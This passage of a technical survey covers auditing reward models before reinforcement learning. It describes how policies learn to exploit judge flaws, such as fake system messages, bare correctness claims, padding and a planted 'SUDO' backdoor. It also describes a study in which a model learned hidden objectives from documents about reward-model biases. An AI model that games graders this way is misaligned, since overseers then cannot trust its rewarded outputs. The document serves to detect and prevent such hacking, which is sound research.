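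This seems to have reduced mainly length bias. Pairs whose chosen response was much longer tended to get less weight, and the link between weight and formatting nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. But length does not explain the whole effect, because reweighting by length alone did far worse. The researchers never specified length as a target, but they chose RM-Bench, which is designed to expose length and formatting biases. The result therefore does not show that susceptibilities can find a bias nobody suspected.

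A side effect of the reweighting is closer to what an auditor would face. On safety prompts that a model should answer, accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44.1 percentage points. The researchers suspected that the cause was training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of 0.27 compared with 0.97 overall. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13.3 points, and the gain on hard pairs remained. This is strong evidence that the low weights caused much of the fall, although the researchers thought of checking refusals themselves.

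Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each new set of weights requires a full retraining run. Developers can avoid repeating this work for every model, because the same weights raised hard-pair accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points on a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points.

In principle, φ can be any quantity that depends on the reward model's weights. An auditor could use the score gap between texts with and without a suspicious feature, then look for the training pairs that widen it.

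### Finding shortcuts from text alone

An auditor can also search for biases without examining the reward model's internals. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a test that a program can run. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. They then checked whether a trained classifier relied on a pattern by having a language model remove it from the text while preserving the meaning, and measuring how the classifier's prediction changed.

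In a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The language model BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, yet neither model relied on it. Finding out which shortcuts a model uses therefore requires testing the model, because the text shows only which ones are available.

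Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the preference pairs in RewardBench 2, but did not test a reward model on the patterns they found. In one subset, length and formatting distinguished the rejected responses. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals multiplied the odds of a label by 161, which may reflect that refusing is often the right response there. These findings are properties of a benchmark, although the paper describes them as known reward-model biases. An auditor would learn more by searching the reward model's own training pairs and then using the model to rescore edited responses.

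Rescoring needs no access to activations, so a sparse autoencoder is worth the effort only if it finds biases that this procedure misses. It might do so in two cases:

- Some biases, such as a preference for a certain tone, are hard to write as a program. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot see them.
- Some features are too rare to pass a statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava used 5,000 examples to discover patterns, and self-endorsement at a rate of 0.1% would appear in about five of them. Its weight in the reward head would be just as large however rarely it appeared.

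No one seems to have run both methods on the same reward model and compared which found the exploits that a policy later used.

An autoencoder is also unlikely to have a feature for a pattern that never occurs in its training text. Even if it has one, the auditor has no examples from which to name the feature if the pattern never occurs in the audit responses. A pattern that occurs in 0.1% of responses has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found the backdoor's features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger "SUDO", which an auditor who did not know the trigger could not have done.

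A large w·d_i also does not show what in a response activates the feature. Attribution and patching gave different results about which components of a reward model matter, so an auditor should not report a bias based on a ranking alone. Scoring matched pairs of responses that differ in the suspected property tests whether that property changes the score. Suppressing the feature, with random features as a control, tests whether the feature mediates the effect.

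### Separating spurious factors from genuine ones

Even a complete list of features would not show which ones are spurious. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden factors underlie each text, some of them genuine reasons to prefer it and others spurious. It proves that, under certain conditions, a representation learned from data can contain all the information in the genuine factors and none from the spurious ones.

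If developers have a label for the spurious attribute, such as length, they can define the genuine factors as those statistically independent of it. They can recover these factors if changing the label changes the probability of every event that depends on the spurious factors. This approach requires someone to have already named the bias. The definition can also discard a genuine factor that varies with length, such as detail.

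Without a label, recovery depends on differences between annotators. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, and that both the texts and the weights vary enough. The factors that all annotators share are then recoverable. These are exactly the genuine factors if two more conditions hold:

- Every annotator cares about every genuine factor.
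- No spurious factor influences all of them.

Suppose one annotator favours correctness, clarity and length, and another favours correctness, clarity and flattery. Keeping only the factors they share removes length and flattery. But if the second annotator also favours long answers, length is kept too, and the annotators' choices alone can't distinguish it from a genuine reason to prefer an answer.

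Because the theorems do not recover the spurious factors, an auditor could at best measure how much of the score comes from outside the genuine part, and would still have to work out which exploits are responsible.

The experiments cover only the case where the label is known. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers in the test data. In the worst test condition, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary one built on the same base model.

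The version without labels would be more useful for finding unlisted biases, but its conditions are hard to meet. It requires data on which annotator made each choice, and it fails for any bias that all the annotators share.

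## Estimating which flaws the policy will reach

A flaw in the reward model affects training only if the policy produces responses that exploit it. For example, a reward head may give self-endorsement a very large weight, but training cannot reinforce self-endorsement if the policy never endorses its own answers. The auditor therefore has to sample the policy as well as examine the reward model.

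### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues proposed a score that combines the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) for a pattern with the pattern's propensity p, the share of the starting policy's responses that show it. With N responses per training step, the pattern earns on average

exposure = N × p × FPR

rewards per step. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge accepts it, so the pattern with the highest exposure should be the first one the policy learns to exploit.

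For example, suppose that N = 256 and that the judge has two flaws:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 95% | 1.2 |

The auditor should expect the policy to reach flaw A first, because it gets two and a half times as many rewards from A as from B. B is still the worse flaw, because the judge accepts it almost every time.

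### Seven judges and 14 patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. Their 14 patterns included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. The policy produced one of these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns in the policy before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This changed a pattern's propensity but not its false-positive rate, which makes the experiment a causal test of propensity.

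They measured false-positive rates on 471 problems for seven judges of 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and propensities on 4,000 responses for each starting policy and set of prompts. The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps, with 256 responses per step, no drift penalty and the judge's verdict as the only reward:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three starting policies and two sets of prompts, one hard and one easy.
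- Nine runs used three further judges, held out to test whether the results would transfer.
- Three control runs used policies with no planted exploits.

The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, none of them controls. The table shows how often each signal ranked the first exploited pattern top in those 12 runs, and how well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the first four judges:

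| Signal | Ranked the first exploit top | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own responses, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on only 13%. On hard prompts, policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original model in one run.

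Exposure also predicted how soon exploitation would begin. For the 12 first exploits, the onset step t and the exposure x roughly followed

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

so halving the exposure about doubles the wait. In the example, this gives step 89 for pattern A, with a 90% window from about 47 to 166, and step 230 for pattern B.

### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten new runs. Four of these repeated earlier runs with a rule blocking one pattern, as if the developers had patched that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of the four, while false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the remaining run, the judge accepted the pattern predicted by exposure 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the pattern had little advantage and training did not favour it.

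In the other six runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The more frequent pattern took hold first in four runs, and the pattern that the judge accepted more often took hold first in the other two. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold first in all six runs, but neither of its factors did so alone. In the nine runs where exposure predicted the right pattern, onset fell inside the predicted window. However, the windows are wide, and onset came early in all six runs with two planted patterns, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

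The researchers trained these six policies only after checking that the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next one. The six correct predictions therefore show that exposure works when one value is clearly the highest, but they provide little evidence about cases where the top two are close. The 12 successes in the main runs also come from only three starting policies. If each starting policy is counted once, including those in the two-pattern runs, exposure was right for all nine, propensity for four and false-positive rate for two.

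A more basic limit is that the evidence comes from one small policy and one kind of task. In the main runs, exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than natural fine-tuning data would usually contain. The method also uses only outputs, so it supports auditing before reinforcement learning but provides no evidence that a reward model's activations predict exploitation.

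### Hard prompts

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard prompts, which the policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. On easy prompts, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

GRPO's group normalisation can explain this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore stood out more on a hard prompt, where its advantage was about 2.6 times as large. Lyu and colleagues include this effect in a second score, the expected advantage:

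p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. For patterns A and B, it gives:

| Prompts | q₀ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.21 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Easy | 0.64 | −0.002 | 0.003 |

On easy prompts, the judge accepts A less often than an ordinary response, so training discourages A. The second score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by ranking patterns like A lower.

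The hard and easy prompts came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Difficulty can also change propensity. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, and most of the five models tested used them more often as the games got harder. An auditor should therefore measure propensity on the prompts planned for training.

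### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In four runs, the policy first exploited the more frequent of two planted patterns. In three of those runs, the less frequent pattern took hold 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

The expected advantage explains these takeovers. Once most responses contain pattern A, the judge accepts about 60% of each group. A response with pattern B, which the judge accepts 95% of the time, then has a positive expected advantage, while one with pattern A has almost none. B can take over as long as the policy still samples it. In a fourth run of this kind, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the first exploit stayed dominant.

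The auditor should therefore report the pattern with the highest exposure as the likely first exploit, and any pattern with a higher false-positive rate as a possible successor. Fixing only the first flaw may achieve little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit in two runs, another took hold 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### Replacing the false-positive rate for a scalar reward model

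A scalar reward model has no false-positive rate, but the expected advantage suggests a replacement. The auditor samples responses from the starting policy, computes the mean score r̄ and standard deviation s for each prompt, and averages

p × (r_exploit − r̄) / s

over the prompts, where r_exploit is the average score of responses that show the pattern and that the gold measure rates poorly. For yes-or-no rewards, r̄ is q₀ and s is √(q₀(1 − q₀)), which gives the score for judges again. No one seems to have tested this version against reinforcement learning with a scalar reward model.

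It does have some theoretical support. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. Each response y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its probability is proportional to e^(θ·φ(y)), where θ holds the policy's weights. The exponent θ·φ(y) then changes during training at the rate

π(y)A(y)|φ(y)|² + Σ π(z)A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

where π is the current policy, A is the advantage and the sum runs over all other responses z. The first term is propensity times advantage, scaled by the size of the feature vector. The second means that an exploit can also spread because the policy represents it similarly to other responses that earn high rewards. These are the policy's features, so an auditor cannot read this spillover from the reward model's h.

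The first term is negative for a response that scores below the policy's average, so a large w·v alone does not make a bias dangerous. If self-endorsement adds 3 points but wrong answers otherwise score 5 points below average, a self-endorsing wrong answer scores 2 points below average. Self-endorsement could still spread among correct answers.

This also means that easy prompts may not protect a scalar reward model. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on writing tasks and secretly added a reward for the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the task was nearly impossible, and after 47 to 51 steps when the policy already did the task perfectly. It took 58 to 77 steps when the policy could still improve at the task.

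The two results differ because a yes-or-no judge gives no extra reward for adding an exploit to a correct answer, whereas Prime Intellect added the two rewards together. Once every response did the task well, the word was the only remaining difference between them. Scalar reward models probably behave more like Prime Intellect's reward, because padding can raise the score of a correct answer too.

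### Choosing patterns with the hidden states

Exposure can only rank the patterns already on the auditor's list, but signals from h can suggest more patterns to test. These signals include a bias direction with a large w·v, an autoencoder feature with a large w·d_i, and a group of unusual best-of-n winners. The auditor can also run the policy's responses through the reward model and count how often a feature is active, which gives a propensity without a separate text detector.

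Combining the two measurements changes which flaws take priority. In the earlier example, self-endorsement added 3 points but appeared in 0.1% of responses, while step-by-step working added 1 point and appeared in 60%. Each flaw's score is its frequency times its advantage. In a GRPO group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.47, so self-endorsement scores at most 0.001 × 2.47, or about 0.002. Step-by-step working has an advantage of about 0.8, so it scores about 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.5. The policy will therefore learn to show its working before it learns self-endorsement. Once every response shows its working, self-endorsement is by far the largest remaining difference in reward.

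The reward head's weights help predict which exploits the policy will end up using after long training, while propensity helps predict which it will reach first. So an auditor who knows only w·d_i cannot tell whether an exploit will appear at step 50 or step 5,000.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The same dependence on the policy limits any ranking of reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce. Let V be the variance of the scores over the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

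V^(−1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for both proxy and gold reward.

For a linear reward head with weights w, the reward variance on one prompt is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance of the representation h over the policy's responses. Σ depends on the policy even though w is fixed, so geometry measured on one policy's responses may not apply to another's.

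Two further theorems follow for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each response:

- A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise gold reward, while one that misranks almost every pair can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above all the others.
- For some pairs of reward models, the first trains one starting policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, and the second does the reverse.

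Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore cannot determine which reward model will train a policy better. The researchers tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against several reward models. One ranked every response exactly as the gold measure did, but its scores were close together. Training against it raised gold reward more slowly than training against less accurate models. Across the reward models, reward variance had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the gain in proxy reward after one pass through the prompts, and 0.71 with the gain in gold reward. With only six reward models, the 0.71 correlation is not statistically significant.

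Variance measures how strongly a reward model pushes the policy, but not whether it pushes in a good direction. Among four public reward models in the same paper, the one with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the highest gold reward. The most concerning combination is high variance with low accuracy on the policy's own responses, and an auditor can measure both before training.

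Developers who have already trained policies against other reward models can estimate the new policy more directly by combining those policies. *PoEM* (2026) tested this for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using policies trained against five smaller models from the same family. The combination achieved the full gain in proxy reward. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter model than a second training run was.

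The five smaller reward models were trained on the same preference data as the large one. Together, their scores explained 87% of the variation in its scores for responses to the same prompt, while those of nine reward models from other developers explained 55%. An auditor could search the combined policy's responses for exploits, but the result is about proxy reward and similarity between policies, so it does not show that the search would find any.

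### Exploits too rare to sample

If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its propensity is probably below 0.075%. At that propensity and 256 responses per step, it would be rewarded at most 0.19 times per step on average. The auditor still has to decide whether a pattern this rare can be ignored.

For short training, theory suggests so. In the simplified setting of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, suppose that proxy and gold reward differ only on a set of rare responses. Training on either reward then gives nearly the same policy up to time T, provided that the starting probability of the set is below

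2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T))

where ε is the largest allowed difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses, Δ is the largest reward error and B is the largest feature norm. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, this threshold is about one in a million at T = 1 and one in 24 billion at T = 2. The guarantee therefore weakens very quickly as training gets longer.

Prime Intellect also found that rare exploits can take over. In separate runs, the company asked for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word each time:

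| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" started with an exposure of about 0.2 rewards per step, at 128 responses per step, but reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. In the main runs with LLM judges, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Prime Intellect used a learning rate a hundred times as high, which may explain much of the difference, so an exposure that was safe under one training recipe may not be safe under another.

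The experiment does not show what happens to an exploit that occurs once in a million responses, so it does not support the company's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. All six starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so the estimate for "Tuesday" seems to be based on a single story.

Importance sampling can in principle measure such rates without a million samples. The auditor makes the exploit more likely, then gives each exploit found a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a policy begins its reasoning with a certain phrase once in 100,000 responses, and a tenth of those responses end in an exploit. The true rate is one in a million. If the auditor inserts the phrase in half of 1,000 responses, about 50 of them will contain the exploit. Each gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million.

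The research group EleutherAI tried this on coding problems with planted loopholes. To find phrases that lead to exploits, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the policy on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy write out its reasoning and used the first few words. They compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling as the policy learned to exploit:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
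|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were far too low because most early exploits did not come from reasoning about exploits. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the policy had written code that happened to fool the checker. An auditor should therefore not treat a low estimate as evidence that an exploit is absent.

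The trend in the estimates was more useful. The slope over the first three evaluated checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that did not, while the slope over the first two had an AUROC of 0.90. But in ten of the 16 cases the exploit type did not become common, and eight of those ten came from models that had not trained on exploits. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Because the trend requires checkpoints from a run already under way, it may be useful for monitoring training but can't yet forecast exploits before training starts.

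### Forecasting onset from smaller runs

Propensity alone also cannot say when an exploit will dominate: Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more at the start could reach that point later. Their simulator, fitted to earlier runs, imitates the planned one:

1. Estimate from the starting policy's responses how often each prompt leads to a correct answer, a hack or something else.
2. Pick the prompts scheduled for the next step and draw the planned number of responses from these probabilities.
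3. Compute each response's advantage within its group, as GRPO would.
4. Shift the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch, by amounts learned from the earlier runs.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 produces one simulated run, and 100 simulated runs give a distribution of onsets. The simulator learned from ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. The ten smaller runs took about 133 GPU-hours, the same compute as two or three of the larger runs.

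The average error of 11.3% looks slightly better than it should. One of the eight recipes has an error of exactly zero for both the simulator and the comparison with real runs, probably because no run of that recipe reached onset, in which case the paper records the final step. Excluding that recipe raises the average error to 12.9%, still less than half the 26.9% obtained from five real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of training prompts. On average, onset came 97% later with four orders chosen this way than with four standard orders. Putting the easiest prompts first led to earlier onset than many of the other orders did, perhaps because correct answers become rare once only hard prompts remain.

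The simulator needs earlier runs in which hacking occurred, a detector for the hack, and the same pool of prompts. It treats all hacks as one category. It can therefore forecast when a known loophole will dominate, but not which flaw in a new reward model the policy will find. It complements exposure, which identifies the exploit but predicts its timing only roughly.

### Learning about the reward model's biases

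These estimates all assume that a policy finds an exploit by sampling it, but a policy can also learn exploits from text about reward models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model also began to exploit the other five, although no training example had rewarded it for doing so.

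The documents alone barely changed the model's behaviour, and without them the later training produced much less exploitation of the held-out biases. The effect therefore needed both the descriptions and the rewards for similar behaviour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reproduced it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on pairs of high-reward and low-reward responses led the model to exploit held-out biases, but training it only to imitate high-reward responses did not.

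This means that a policy that is unlikely to exploit a flaw before training may become more likely to do so once it earns rewards for related exploits. It is also a reason to keep audit reports out of the policy's training data.

Probes on the policy may reveal such learning before it affects many responses. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how the tests might be exploited. Their PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which the model answers all three questions well.

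The score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became sustained. Among checkpoints where the policy hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high score had a hack rate of 37% only 20 steps later. The policy's activations also predicted the three kinds of answer, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and these signals appeared a few steps before the answers did.

This is an early warning during training, and the warning time depends partly on hindsight. Beigi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.35 to describe the finished runs, and derived the activation directions from step 200, when hacking was already common. Anyone monitoring a new run would need a threshold and directions from an earlier run.

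One of their results is relevant to an audit before training. When they switched a hacking policy to the gold reward, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A starting policy that has already trained against an exploitable reward may therefore return to the exploit much sooner than its current hack rate suggests.

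## Attacking the reward model in a small trial run

Exposure covers only patterns that the auditor has listed and that the starting policy already produces. A trial run can find others. The auditor trains a small policy against the reward model, collects the high-scoring responses and checks them with the gold measure. Each training step makes rewarded patterns more common, so the policy can reach responses that the starting policy would almost never produce.

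By reading h alone, an auditor can see that the reward head gives a direction a large weight, but they still have to find text that moves h in that direction. A trial run produces high-scoring text but doesn't show why it scores well, and it finds only responses that one policy happens to produce. The two methods work well together because the auditor can compute h for the trial's highest-scoring responses and see which directions raised the reward.

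### Three attacks in order of cost

Best-of-n takes the least compute. At the rate Coste and colleagues reported for their small models, drawing and scoring 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts would take about 14 GPU-hours. A pattern that occurs once in a million responses would have only a 23% chance of appearing among those 256,000 responses.

A short reinforcement learning run can amplify a pattern once the policy has sampled it. In the coding experiments by Deng and colleagues, one run took about 13 GPU-hours with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and 49 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Their forecasts of larger runs from smaller ones are the best evidence that trials can predict the main run, but they concern known loopholes in coding tasks and do not use hidden states. The trial should copy the main run's settings, which can affect when hacking begins. For example, hacking began earlier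 when the policy wrote more responses per prompt.

One trial is not enough, because the same policy may learn to hack in some runs and not in others. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy ten times on each of several sets of coding problems with a loophole. The policy learned to hack in all ten runs on the hardest set but in only six on the easiest. If hacking emerges in 60% of runs, a single trial would miss it 40% of the time, and three trials would all miss it about 6% of the time. A short trial may also end before a later exploit replaces the first, as happened in some of the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

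The option that takes the most compute is training a dedicated attacker, a policy rewarded for fooling the reward model and not just for scoring well. In the Adv-RM experiments, training an attacker with 8 billion parameters took about 192 GPU-hours, the same as ordinary policy training. This training also requires a way to identify which high scores are undeserved.

### Adv-RM: a second reward model as the check

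Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for responses that the target reward model scores highly and the other does not. With r₁ for the target's score, r₂ for the other model's score and T for the starting policy's average r₁ on the prompt, the attacker's reward is

- r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ is above T
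- r₁ minus a large constant otherwise

Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10 and T = 0, three made-up responses get these rewards:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Exploit of the target only | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| Exploit of both reward models | 3 | 3 | −27 |

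The attacker gets its lowest reward for the exploit that works on both models, although a policy in ordinary training would get its highest reward for it. Adv-RM therefore steers the attacker away from any error the two models share, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading public reward models. Four people, who did not know which method had produced each response, compared 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred a response that people considered worse:

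| Reward model | Swapping words for synonyms | Ordinary training, continued too long | Adv-RM | Weakness that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | No punctuation |

The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the models, so reusing exploits found on one reward model is a poor substitute for attacking another directly. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1 classified 71% of the attacks as successful and Llama 405B only 24%, perhaps because some attacks also fooled the judges.

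High success rates show that exploits exist, but not that ordinary training would find them. The attacker had r₂ to guide it towards bad responses, while the main policy will have only r₁. For the weaker attack in the third column, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In their synthetic tests, such a policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, like too much formatting. For an audit, this attack is probably the better guide to what the main run will produce, and Adv-RM to how badly the reward model can fail.

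### Retraining on the attacks

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an above-average response from the starting policy and marked the attack as the rejected response. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Adding more pairs made the resulting policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

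With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with the original. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it would not have revealed the improvement. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for training one reward model and one policy in the usual way.

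When attacks stop succeeding, the reward model may still be vulnerable to a different kind of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected responses step by step to make them outscore the chosen ones. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model against token swaps guided by its gradients cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%. But swaps suggested by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. The search allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, and Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller searches make reward models look more robust than they are.

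Partial robustness in a reward model can still improve the policies trained with it. When Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of adversarial training in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, policies trained with that model won about 46% of comparisons with policies from the ordinary reward model and lost 39% to 43%. An auditor can therefore use attack success to compare reward models, as long as the attacks and their budget are the same for each model.

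### Adversarial Reward Auditing: hidden states as the check

A method that reads the reward model's hidden states comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) trains two networks against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a policy that looks for exploits. The Auditor is a classifier with 25 to 50 million parameters that reads h and outputs A, its estimate of the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

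r + 0.5 log A − 0.1 · KL

so it earns more if its exploits also escape the classifier. Lowering A from 0.9 to 0.1 costs it about 1.1 points. The two networks take turns learning, and a stored set of earlier exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

The Auditor needs examples of both classes. Responses that people preferred serve as genuine ones. Hacker responses cannot all serve as exploits, since some are good answers, so ARA selects them with a geometric score. For one prompt, let the preferred, rejected and Hacker responses have hidden states h_w, h_l and h_k, and scores r_w, r_l and r_k. The calculation has three steps:

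1. Compute C, the cosine of the angle between h_w − h_l and h_k − h_l. It is 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does.
2. Compute the excess reward G = (r_k − r_w) / |r_w − r_l|, or 0 if this is negative.
3. Multiply: S = (1 − C) × G.

A high S means that the response outscores the preferred one by moving h in some other direction. In the earlier example with w = (1, 0.5, 0.5), the annotator preferred A, with h = (2, 1, 1) and a score of 3, to B, with h = (1, 1, 2) and a score of 2.5. The preference direction is (1, 0, −1), towards more correctness and less length. Two responses that both score 4.5 then get very different values of S:

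| Hacker's response | h | Difference from B | C | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with a lot of padding | (1, 1, 6) | (0, 0, 4) | −0.71 | 3 | 5.1 |
| More correct and shorter | (4, 1, 0) | (3, 0, −2) | 0.98 | 3 | 0.06 |

The score fails when the annotators share the bias. Suppose that in another pair they preferred (2, 1, 2) to (2, 1, 1), where the two responses differ only in length. A padded response with h = (2, 1, 6) then has C = 1 and S = 0, however high its reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that exploits aligned with the preference direction may need other methods.

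The excess reward, G, accounts for most of the Auditor's performance. The Auditor separated exploits from genuine responses with an average AUROC of 0.82 when its training examples were selected using S, and 0.78 when they were selected using G alone. An auditor can compute G from scores, without hidden states. The classifier also does not simply measure alignment with the preference direction, because its AUROC was still 0.79 on a test set where genuine responses had low alignment and exploits had high alignment.

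### Effects on trained policies

Once the Auditor is trained, ARA freezes it and trains a new policy on r × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. At γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This works only if the rewards r are positive, because moving a negative reward toward zero would raise it. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so anyone copying the method has to set it first.

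These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Gaming of code tests | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
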